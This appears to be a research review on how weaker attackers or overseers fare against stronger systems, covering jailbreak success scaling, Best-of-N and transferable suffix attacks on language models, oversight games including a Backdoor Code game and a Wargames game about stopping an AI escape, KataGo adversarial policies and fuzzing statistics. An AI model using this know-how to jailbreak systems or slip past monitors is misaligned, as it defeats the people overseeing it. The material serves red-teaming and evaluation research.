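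The strength of the attacker also mattered during training. Models trained against the strong white-box attack also became more robust to a weaker one that used random strings. Training against random strings gave little protection against the white-box attack, especially for large models. A developer whose in-house attacker is weak may therefore end up with a model that resists that attacker but few others.

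Even training against the strong attack had a narrow effect. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the researchers moved the added string from the end of the input to slightly earlier, but no model reliably did when they moved it to the beginning. The attacker was no more capable and understood the target no better, but its string was now in a position that the training hadn't covered.

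### Whether capable targets are harder to attack

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets resisted attack better, while Howe and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably more robust. Safety training may explain the difference. Most of Howe and colleagues' models had no safety training when the researchers compared them by size. The exceptions, versions of Qwen2.5 that answer questions in ordinary language, had already been safety-trained, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues suggest that this is because large models learn more from each example of an attack.

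So capability seems to help a target mainly by making its safety training more effective. If so, the fall in success that Panfilov and colleagues measured depends partly on developers' choices about safety training. The formula would probably overestimate the safety of a very capable model released with little of it. The wide spread in results among Hagendorff and colleagues' targets also supports this explanation.

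The experiments agree more about attackers than about targets. Attackers succeed more often when they have greater general capability or more computing power. But the experiments don't show how much computing power would make up for a given gap in capability. Panfilov and colleagues capped every attacker at 25 attempts, while Howe and colleagues varied the amount of search but not the attacker's intelligence. An experiment that varied both capability and number of attempts on the same targets would show whether a weak model with 10,000 attempts finds the same flaws as a strong one with 25, or only more of the easy ones.

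Howe and colleagues advise testers to study how ASR changes with the attacker's budget, as well as the result at one budget. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts to get the house price from the email assistant on each of many mailboxes. If its ASR is zero at both ten and 100 attempts, the test gives little idea of what would happen at 10,000. If the rate climbs steadily from 1% at ten attempts to 4% at 100, the tester has good reason to expect more leaks from an attacker that makes more attempts.

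### Weaker models as overseers

In some tests, the weaker model has to recognise a stronger model's misbehaviour instead of provoking it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In each, a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", which is usually the more capable model. The Guard's work is more like a judge's or an auditor's than an attacker's, but it raises the same question of how much weaker than its target a tester can be and still be effective.

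The researchers gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers.

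The expected relationship between a model's general capability and its skill at a game has three stages. Below some level of capability, the model can't play the game, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises with capability, until the model plays about as well as anyone can and further improvement stops helping. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy broadly followed this pattern, though some of the weaker models did not.

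In the four oversight games, capability paid off very differently:

| Game | The Guard's task | How skill changed with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | Rose for both sides, faster for Guards |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rose for Guards, flat for Houdinis |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Rose for both sides, much faster for Houdinis |
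| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Rose for Guards, roughly flat for Houdinis |

The debate result is for questions that test common misconceptions. On another set of questions, general capability made little difference to either side.

Backdoor Code is the game closest to a search for flaws. More capable Houdinis did better at it mostly because they were better at writing a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults escaped notice no more often than those from weaker models, so the results are less discouraging for weaker testers than they first appear. Even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. However, the programs were short, and Engels and colleagues say that the faults were often obvious to humans, so the result may not hold for a large codebase.

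Engels and colleagues also estimated how likely a chain of overseers is to cover a larger gap. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, the estimated chance of success was 52% in Debate, 14% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9% in Wargames.

This is a reason to be careful with Panfilov and colleagues' formula, which has nearly the same mathematical form as the Elo formula. It uses only the capability gap between attacker and target, so two equally capable models always produce an ASR of about 31%, whether both are weak or both are very strong. Engels and colleagues let attacking and defending skill rise with general capability at different rates. An attacker that keeps pace with its targets in general capability will therefore succeed less often each year if defending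 improves faster than attacking. If attacking improves faster, the attacker can fall somewhat behind and still succeed as often as before.

An attacker in the lowest of the three stages lacks the minimum skill for its task, so its sensitivity is close to zero. Its benchmark score may not reveal this, but testing it on a positive control, such as a system that other attackers routinely break, would.

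## Experiments in which a weaker attacker beats a stronger system

In the board game Go, a program that loses to beginners has beaten one of the world's strongest programs in almost every game. This result is a clear exception to Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap formula, which predicts that an attacker far less capable than its target has very little chance of success.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human.

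The idea of training an opponent to exploit one particular program goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2019), which tested it on simulated humanoid robots. Those robots performed below human level, so they may have been easy to exploit because they weren't very good. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on KataGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level, so a lack of skill can't explain why it was exploitable.

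### An attacker that plays Go badly

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker a small neural network that needs about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's network uses to evaluate a position. They started it from random settings and had it play about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required "grey-box" access, meaning the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights.

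The first successful attacker exploited the scoring rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost every game.

Training a new attacker against the protected version produced a more robust attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo evaluates them poorly. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring.

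The attack also works when KataGo looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions that KataGo examines before each move. These are the results without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker's win rate at 10 million visits is imprecise because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but it doesn't remove the flaw the attacker exploits. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had gone wrong, it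 still chose a losing move every time.

Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, although a later estimate of that total lowers the share to 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, with about half as much training, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Yet the attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it comfortably. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. So a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo would beat the novice. A rating system that gives each player a single score cannot predict all three results.

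Greater skill seems to have made KataGo more vulnerable to an intermediate version of the attacker. This attacker beat strong versions of KataGo that played without search, but did worse against a very early one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early KataGo survived because it made many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

### How people used the same weakness

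An expert Go player on the research team studied records of the attacker's games and learned to copy its strategy without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. Other players later used the strategy against KataGo and four other leading programs.

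Winning by ordinary good play is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. But Shin received two free stones in the deciding game, while the expert using the trick gave the program nine. A month later Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark but no test of it, so it is only weak evidence that current programs still have the flaw.

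KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it to practise and analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. Most were presumably trying to learn from KataGo rather than break it, but they were vastly better at Go than the program that found the weakness. Finding the flaw took a million games of training, but an expert with some game records could then use it. This matters for safety testing because real attackers can copy attacks they could not have discovered themselves.

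### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues gave the attacker about 50% more training, it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

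Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would hold. They attacked two later versions of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for much longer. They also took the 2022 version through nine rounds of repair, training the target against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new target. Finally, they built a Go program with another type of neural network, called a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the design of KataGo's network. New attackers beat all of these targets:

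| Target | Target's visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

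The transformer is a weaker example of a low-compute attack, since it had so little training that its attacker used more than four times as much computing. The result still suggests that the design of KataGo's network isn't the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

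The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the target searched deeply. In the nine-round experiment, each new target quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained against. But that didn't protect it against the next attacker, which usually made a slightly different kind of ring. An amateur player could easily have defended against any of these attacks. The repair also weakened KataGo, and the original version beat the nine-round version in 66% of their games at 4,096 visits.

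Another design did better against the old attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines transformer parts with more traditional ones. This network cut the ring attacker's average success rate from 70% to 24%, but the paper leaves other attack strategies to future work. This result is therefore comparable to KataGo's early success against the original attacker, which didn't last once the attacker had more training. Researchers see a similar pattern when they retest language models' defences with adaptive attacks.

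### Two findings from language models

Weak attackers have succeeded against language models too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues computed jailbreaks on small open models and found that the same inputs also worked on larger ones. A small model could stand in for a more capable target as long as the two shared enough weaknesses. The Go attack also carried over to other programs, though much less reliably. Without training against either program, the ring attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which even the best human players almost never beat.

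Hughes and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain from repetition in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their attack success rate kept rising with the number of tries, *N*, and roughly followed

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants that depend on the target. Because the curve is so regular, they could forecast an attack's success using a tenth of the tries.

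The ASR rises more slowly with repeated tries when some requests are harder than others, because the later tries go mostly to the hard ones. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests have a 10% chance of working on each independent try, and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The ASR is about 33% after ten tries per request, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. If every request had the average chance of about 5%, the ASR would be above 99% after 100 tries.

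Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success does not follow a clean power law, the type of formula Hughes and colleagues used. Other researchers had reported that success speeds up when *N* is very large, but the same paper suggests this may only reflect the limited size of the test sets. A finite test set always has a hardest request, and once only the few hardest are left, the remaining failures disappear quickly. Testers should therefore be careful about predicting the result of a million tries from 100, although nobody disputes that more tries bring more successes.

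These results come from older models, including GPT-4o, which Hughes and colleagues tested, so the success rates shouldn't be applied to the models of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI says that its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, so inputs from 2023 probably work much less often on them. But a system that resists old inputs can still fail on new ones, as the repairs to KataGo show. Repetition also remains a concern, and *Escaping Alignment* studied it as recently as September 2026.

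### What took the place of general capability

The Go attacker made up for its poor play by training against a single target. It could query KataGo's network without limit, and its feedback was perfect because every game ended in a clear win or loss. Zou and colleagues had full access to small models that resembled the target. Hughes and colleagues needed only the target's outputs, many attempts, and a judge that could pick out the successes. The human Go expert had neither special access to the programs nor a million practice games, but knew what the weakness was. Fuzzers also depend on many attempts.

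Extra resources don't always make an attacker stronger. Wang and colleagues let their attacker look further ahead before each move, but found no benefit beyond 600 visits per move. The attacker's skill came from what it had learned about KataGo, and deeper search couldn't add to that.

For the same reason, a company that can spend weeks training an attacker against its own email assistant may do well even if it starts from a fairly weak model. An outside evaluator with a few hundred queries has much less chance to make up for the attacker's lack of skill.

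### Whether these attackers were really weak

Someone who thinks an attacker must match its target could reply that the Go attacker did so in the only sense that matters, because it was better than KataGo in the positions that decided the game, though worse at Go overall.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in which the first attacker tried its passing trick, and the beginner-level attacker predicted the results far more accurately than KataGo did. Just before the end, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker's predictions were typically off by about two points, while KataGo's were off by more than 220.

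However, this reply changes the claim. A tester can measure an attacker's general capability before choosing it, but learns whether it is strong enough to beat this target only from the result. A rule that attackers must be strong in this second sense is therefore true but doesn't help the tester choose one. It also makes a failed attack uninformative, since anyone can say afterwards that the attacker wasn't strong enough. It is more useful to ask how much access, training and repetition an attacker of a given capability needs to find the flaws that matter, which testers can investigate with positive controls.

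A weaker attacker needs something to make up for its missing capability, and one that hasn't adapted to its target will usually lose. Wang and colleagues also tried simple fixed strategies, such as mirroring KataGo's moves across the board. None of them worked well against KataGo with the passing rule, even when KataGo played without search. The ring attacker won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits when it was 40% of the way through its training.

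### Flaws that a specialised attacker misses

Once an attacker trained to win has found one way of winning, its training does little to push it to find another. The passing trick worked so well that the ring attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked the trick. Most of the new attackers that Tseng and colleagues then trained found variations on the ring. One exception won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. To encourage this attacker to explore, the researchers had started its training from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to make rings.

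These attackers were therefore good at showing that KataGo had *some* flaw, but any one of them could easily miss a particular flaw. It could even miss one it was well suited to find. Tseng and colleagues set two attackers against the KataGo that had been through nine rounds of repair, playing at 4,096 visits. One attacker won 4% of its games and had stopped improving, which might have led a tester to conclude that the repair had nearly worked. The other, with about five times as much training, won 59%. Both relied on rings and neither played good Go, so a tester could not have used their general skill to decide which result to trust.

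## How well fuzzing finds software flaws

The Go attacker learned something about its target. A fuzzer, the program that generates and runs the inputs in fuzzing, can find many flaws without any information about the software it tests. Google has fuzzed its own software and open-source projects continuously since December 2016, on more than 25,000 machines. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that by 2020, fuzzing alone had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

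### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The inputs that a fuzzer generates may be malformed, as Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, and the simplest fuzzers produce them blindly. Coverage-guided fuzzers also keep track of which parts of the program each input reaches. Testing a program that opens image files would go like this:

1. The tester collects a few ordinary inputs, called seeds, such as small valid images.
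2. The tester builds the program with extra code that records which branches run. A branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision point.
3. The fuzzer picks a seed and alters it at random, for instance by flipping some bits or deleting a block.
4. The fuzzer runs the program on the altered file. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file for a programmer to examine.
5. If the file reached a branch that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it usually discards the file. Then it goes back to step 3.

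The fifth step can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose the interesting part of a program runs only if a file begins with four particular bytes, each of which has 256 possible values. A blind fuzzer that guesses all four at once needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so a coverage-guided fuzzer can keep files that have only some of the bytes right. If it changes one of the four bytes at random on each try, always starting from its best file so far, it needs about 1,000 tries per byte, or 4,000 in total. Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury (2020), in *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections*, describe this as gradually reaching deeper into the code.

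The fuzzer also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether a run has exposed a flaw. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has set aside, and these often cause no visible trouble. Testers therefore add a "sanitizer", a set of checks that makes the program crash as soon as such an error happens. Each run then has a clear result without anyone reading the output. But the fuzzer finds only the kinds of flaw the checks cover, so it would miss a flaw that makes a banking program pay the wrong customer without causing a memory error.

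Fuzzing also works because it is fast. In one test by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, a popular fuzzer called AFL tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours, or about 1,500 a second. By comparison, Panfilov and colleagues gave their AI attackers 25 attempts per request.

### Why each further flaw costs more

Böhme and Falk measured how far a fuzzer's speed can make up for its lack of insight. They ran LibFuzzer, a fuzzer developed at Google, four times on each of 263 open-source programs, for six hours per run. They also ran it 20 times on each of 25 programs with a known vulnerability. They ran another fuzzer, AFL, ten times on each of six more programs, for at least four days per run. The experiments took more than four years of processor time.

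They simulated the effect of adding machines. To model a fuzzer with twice as many, they halved the time stamps in the record of a real run, as if the same inputs had arrived twice as fast. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so the results are a best case. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share discoveries did little better than 32 blind ones.

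Doubling the number of machines halved the time the fuzzer took to find the same flaws. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, using 512 machines instead of one cut the average time to find the same vulnerabilities from five hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute. This follows almost automatically from the way the simulation works, so it is less informative than the finding that each doubling of the machines added only a roughly constant number of *new* vulnerabilities. Each additional flaw found in the same time therefore required multiplying the number of machines again.

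A small example shows why. Suppose a program has many flaws. The easiest turns up once in every 1,000 inputs on average, and each of the others is half as likely to turn up as the one before. If one machine tries a million inputs an hour, the expected results are:

| Machines | Time to match one machine's first hour | Flaws found in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 11 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 12 |
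| 1,000 | 4 seconds | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 seconds | 31 |

After an hour, one machine has found nearly all the flaws that turn up much more often than once in a million inputs. Doubling the number of inputs finds only one more flaw, so going from one machine to 1,000 adds ten flaws, and going from 1,000 to a million adds another ten.

Böhme and Falk's simulations used a similar spread of easy and hard flaws and produced the same pattern. The pattern wouldn't hold if every flaw were equally hard to find, or if only one flaw were left. In those cases, doubling the machines would nearly double the chance of finding a flaw, as long as that chance was small to begin with.

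Böhme and Falk measured AFL by the new behaviour it reached, and its results were less regular. On three of the six programs, each doubling of the number of machines added fewer new seeds than the last. The share of branches reached in a program called libxml2 jumped unexpectedly, and a three-month run revealed a second phase of steady discovery. A fuzzer that has slowed down may therefore still have a lot to find.

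Defenders benefit in part from the exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find more bugs. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so the company uses 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs they find. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more. But this protection depends on the attacker using the same fuzzer. A different tool may easily reach a flaw that Google's fuzzer would hit once in a trillion inputs, just as new attackers beat versions of KataGo that had learned to defeat earlier attackers.

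### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

If a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, the tester still wants to know how likely the next input is to cause one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) approaches this question with a method from ecology. Biologists who catch insects in a rainforest never see every species, but counting the species they have caught only once helps them estimate how many they have missed. If nearly every insect they catch belongs to a familiar species, they will probably find few new species. In fuzzing, each input is like an insect, and the path it takes through the program is like its species.

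The estimate itself comes from codebreaking. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their work on the German navy's Enigma machine. The chance that the next input shows new behaviour is approximately

*f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of inputs tried and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once.

Suppose a fuzzer tries 1,000 inputs, which take 30 different paths, and five of those paths appear only once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If we picked one of the 1,000 inputs at random, there would be a 0.5% chance that none of the other 999 took the same path, because only five inputs have a path of their own. The 1,001st input is in almost the same position, but is compared with 1,000 inputs instead of 999.

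An input that exposes a new flaw also counts as new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if the fuzzer hasn't found any flaws, the estimate is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. Böhme calls this chance the residual risk. In his test of AFL on the image library, 447 paths had appeared exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, which gives a bound of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the bound had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

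The rule of three gives a much smaller bound at 12 hours, about five in 100 million, but it uses only the number of inputs. The Good-Turing estimate also shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour, which matters because each new path can change what the fuzzer tries next.

Ecologists can also estimate how many species they have missed. One formula, Chao1, gives approximately *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. In the same test, 447 paths had appeared once and 70 twice after 12 hours, so the formula gives 447²/140, or about 1,430 undiscovered paths. AFL found only about 450 more in the rest of the week, roughly a third of the estimate. After 24 hours the formula gives about 107, but AFL went on to find about 300, so a tester who stopped after a day would have badly underestimated how many paths remained. Across six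 programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, Böhme found that the ecologists' estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as AFL tried more inputs.

### When the attacker changes what it tries

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. An ecologist who sets the same traps in the same forest every night roughly meets this condition, and a blind fuzzer meets it exactly. A coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't, because each discovery gives it a new seed to alter. A flaw that was almost impossible to reach from the earlier seeds may be a small change away from a new one.

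Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimates designed for blind fuzzing substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided fuzzing, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. They call this underestimation "adaptive bias". A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

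The estimate can also be too high. One unusual input may run a thousand pieces of code for the first time. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the 100th input does this, leaving 1,021 pieces of code that have each been reached by only one input. If the formula counts pieces of code instead of whole paths, it gives 1,021/100, or about 10, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached code no other input did. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth that of the Good-Turing estimate.

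The two errors don't reliably cancel out. The first can lead a tester to declare an unsafe program safe, while the second mostly wastes the tester's time.

An AI attacker is likely to break the assumption more severely than a fuzzer. Suppose an attacker sends the email assistant 1,000 emails and gets 30 kinds of reply, five of them only once. The estimated chance that the next email produces a new kind of reply is 0.5%. But if the attacker notices that one of the rare replies came close to revealing the house price, it can write its next 1,000 emails as variations on the email that produced that reply. The 0.5% estimate then no longer applies, because it was based on emails written in a different way. The better an attacker is at learning from its results, the less we can predict about its next attempt from its earlier failures.

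Even a correct estimate covers only what one attacker can do. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for the inputs that AFL can generate from its seeds. A person who understands image files, or a fuzzer with different seeds, could produce other inputs.

### How researchers compared fuzzers

*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) points out that a completely broken fuzzer also finds no bugs. A tester therefore needs to know how good the fuzzer is before trusting a clean result. Fuzzing researchers have struggled to measure this even with a nearly perfect oracle.

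*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems with every evaluation. Most compared fuzzers without enough repeated runs or a proper statistical test, even though two runs of the same fuzzer can differ a lot by chance. Many also used short runs, gave little attention to the choice of seeds, or counted each crash as a separate bug.

Klees and colleagues then tested how much these faults matter. According to the slides *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, they compared AFL with an improved version on five programs, using about 30 runs of 24 hours and several choices of seed, and confirmed that the common faults could produce wrong conclusions. On one program, the fuzzers produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's usual method treated as unique, but programmers had fixed all of them with nine patches. A fuzzer could therefore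 report thousands more "unique" crashes than another and have found fewer bugs.

Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers from leading conferences in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* and found that researchers still often ignored the advice on statistical tests. The team also tried to reproduce the results of eight papers and couldn't fully support the papers' claims. These experiments used public software and an automatic oracle, so they should be easier to reproduce than an attack on a commercial AI model that its developer keeps updating.

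Bugs are rare, so many researchers compare fuzzers by code coverage, or how much of a program's code each one runs. They reason that a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested this approach by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each pairing. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and then two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

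Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman found that as a fuzzer covered more of a program, it also found more bugs, with an average correlation of 0.91. But when they ranked the fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.5. So coverage is a good guide to how a single run is progressing, but a much poorer guide to which fuzzer is best. This is partly because a fuzzer can reach faulty code without triggering the fault. The researchers cite an earlier study in which more than half the bugs turned up in the last two thirds of testing, while coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

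The experiment also shows that a fuzzer's sensitivity can be very low. On seven of the 24 programs, at most two of the ten fuzzers found any bugs, although one of those seven had 36 known bugs.

Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, found another explanation for the disagreement: the bug rankings themselves are unreliable. Using the 2022 data for nine of the fuzzers and 16 test programs, they repeatedly split the programs into two random halves and ranked the fuzzers separately on each half. The average correlation between the two halves' rankings was 0.84 for coverage but only 0.37 for bugs. Coverage on one half even predicted the bug ranking on the other half better, at 0.63, than the bug counts did.

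In a second collection, where the designers had restored 138 old bugs, the bug rankings were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.60, and coverage predicted them about equally well. When each half of the 2022 data contained just one program, the correlation between bug rankings was only 0.07, so knowing which fuzzer found the most bugs in one program barely helped predict which would find the most in another.

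### What a language model adds to fuzzing

When Böhme and Falk asked security practitioners about the exponential growth in computing needed to find more flaws, several replied that better fuzzers would help more than extra machines. One pointed out that a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its inputs can cover more code with a fraction of the computing. In the invented example above, knowledge that made every remaining flaw 1,000 times more likely to be found would help as much as using 1,000 machines.

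Until recently, people had to supply this knowledge. They chose the seeds, described the format of the inputs and wrote the "driver", a short program that connects the fuzzer to the code under test. A fuzzer can't find a flaw in a function that no driver calls. Language models can now write drivers. In November 2024, Google's security team reported that AI-generated drivers had helped its fuzzers find 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had probably been there for two decades. Google judged that the existing human-written drivers couldn't have found it.

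Using a language model to write every input is harder to justify. Böhme and Falk cite earlier work showing that even the most effective method does worse than blind fuzzing if it takes too long to produce each test. If a language model needs five seconds to write an input and a fuzzer tries 1,500 a second, each of the model's inputs must be 7,500 times as likely to expose the flaw as each of the fuzzer's for the model to match the fuzzer.

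A fuzzer finds easy flaws faster than a model that writes the inputs itself. If a flaw turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the fuzzer finds it in less than a second, before the model has finished writing its first input. But a flaw that turns up once in a trillion inputs would take the fuzzer about 21 years on one machine. A model that understands the program well enough to trigger that flaw once in 1,000 tries needs about an hour and a half. The model's understanding therefore helps most with flaws that remain after long fuzzing, and AI agents have found such flaws in heavily fuzzed code. A model that writes a driver for the fuzzer gets some of both advantages, because it uses its understanding once and the fuzzer then runs at full speed.

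### Which lessons apply to AI targets

The exponential cost result probably has a counterpart for AI targets, because language models also seem to have a few easy flaws and many hard ones. Hughes and colleagues' attack success rates rose with more attempts, but more and more slowly. If a developer repeatedly attacks its model and fixes what it finds, an outsider with the same attacker and a smaller budget will probably find little. As with fuzzing, this is much weaker evidence about what an outsider with a different attacker would find. The prediction also assumes that retraining removes the flaws.

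The lessons about evaluation apply more directly. Testers should repeat each attack campaign, report the attempt budget and try several targets before ranking attackers. They should count distinct weaknesses as well as successful attacks. If 5,000 successful emails all exploit the same weakness in the email assistant, the attacker has found one flaw, just as thousands of crashes can come from one bug that a single patch fixes. It is harder to tell which successful attacks on a language model share a cause, because there is usually no patch that stops one group of them.

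Without a reliable oracle, testers are limited in how much they can rely on making many attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, it would raise about 636,000 false alarms in a campaign of 63.6 million attempts, the number AFL made in 12 hours. If the real flaw appeared once in a million attempts, testers would have to find about 64 genuine failures among those false alarms. A second, more careful judge could remove some of the false alarms, but it would also have to be extremely accurate. Testers can use far more attempts where they can build something close to an oracle, such as a search for the exact house price in outgoing mail.

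Code coverage has no good equivalent for language models either. An ordinary program runs different code for different inputs, so a fuzzer can detect when an input reaches new code. A language model does largely the same calculations whether it is writing a polite reply or leaking a secret, so a record of which code ran reveals almost nothing about its behaviour. An AI attacker can use a judge's score as feedback instead, but that score only measures how close an email came to causing a leak, not which kinds of behaviour the attacker has never tried.

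This also undermines the Good-Turing estimate, which requires a way to decide whether two behaviours are the same. In software, the tester can compare which branches of the code ran, but for the email assistant the tester has to choose a rule. If the tester sorts 1,000 replies into "answered", "refused" and "asked a question", every category will probably appear many times, and the estimated chance of new behaviour will be zero. If any difference in wording counts as a new behaviour, nearly all of the same replies will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. A tester who wants to use the estimate should therefore choose categories that separate the failures that matter, fix them before the test, and publish them with the result.

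## Programs that write exploits, from 2008 to the AI agents of 2026

A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but most crashes are of no use to an attacker. Developers also have far more bugs than they can fix. In January 2013, the public bug list for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, had more than 103,000 open entries. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), an overview by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a program that writes 12 bytes into a space declared as 11 bytes long. This bug looks dangerous in the source code, but it usually does no harm because most compilers leave a little spare room.

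An exploit removes the doubt. If an input really does let an outsider run commands on the machine, the flaw matters and the report isn't a false alarm. Automated exploit generation has four stages:

1. Find a flaw.
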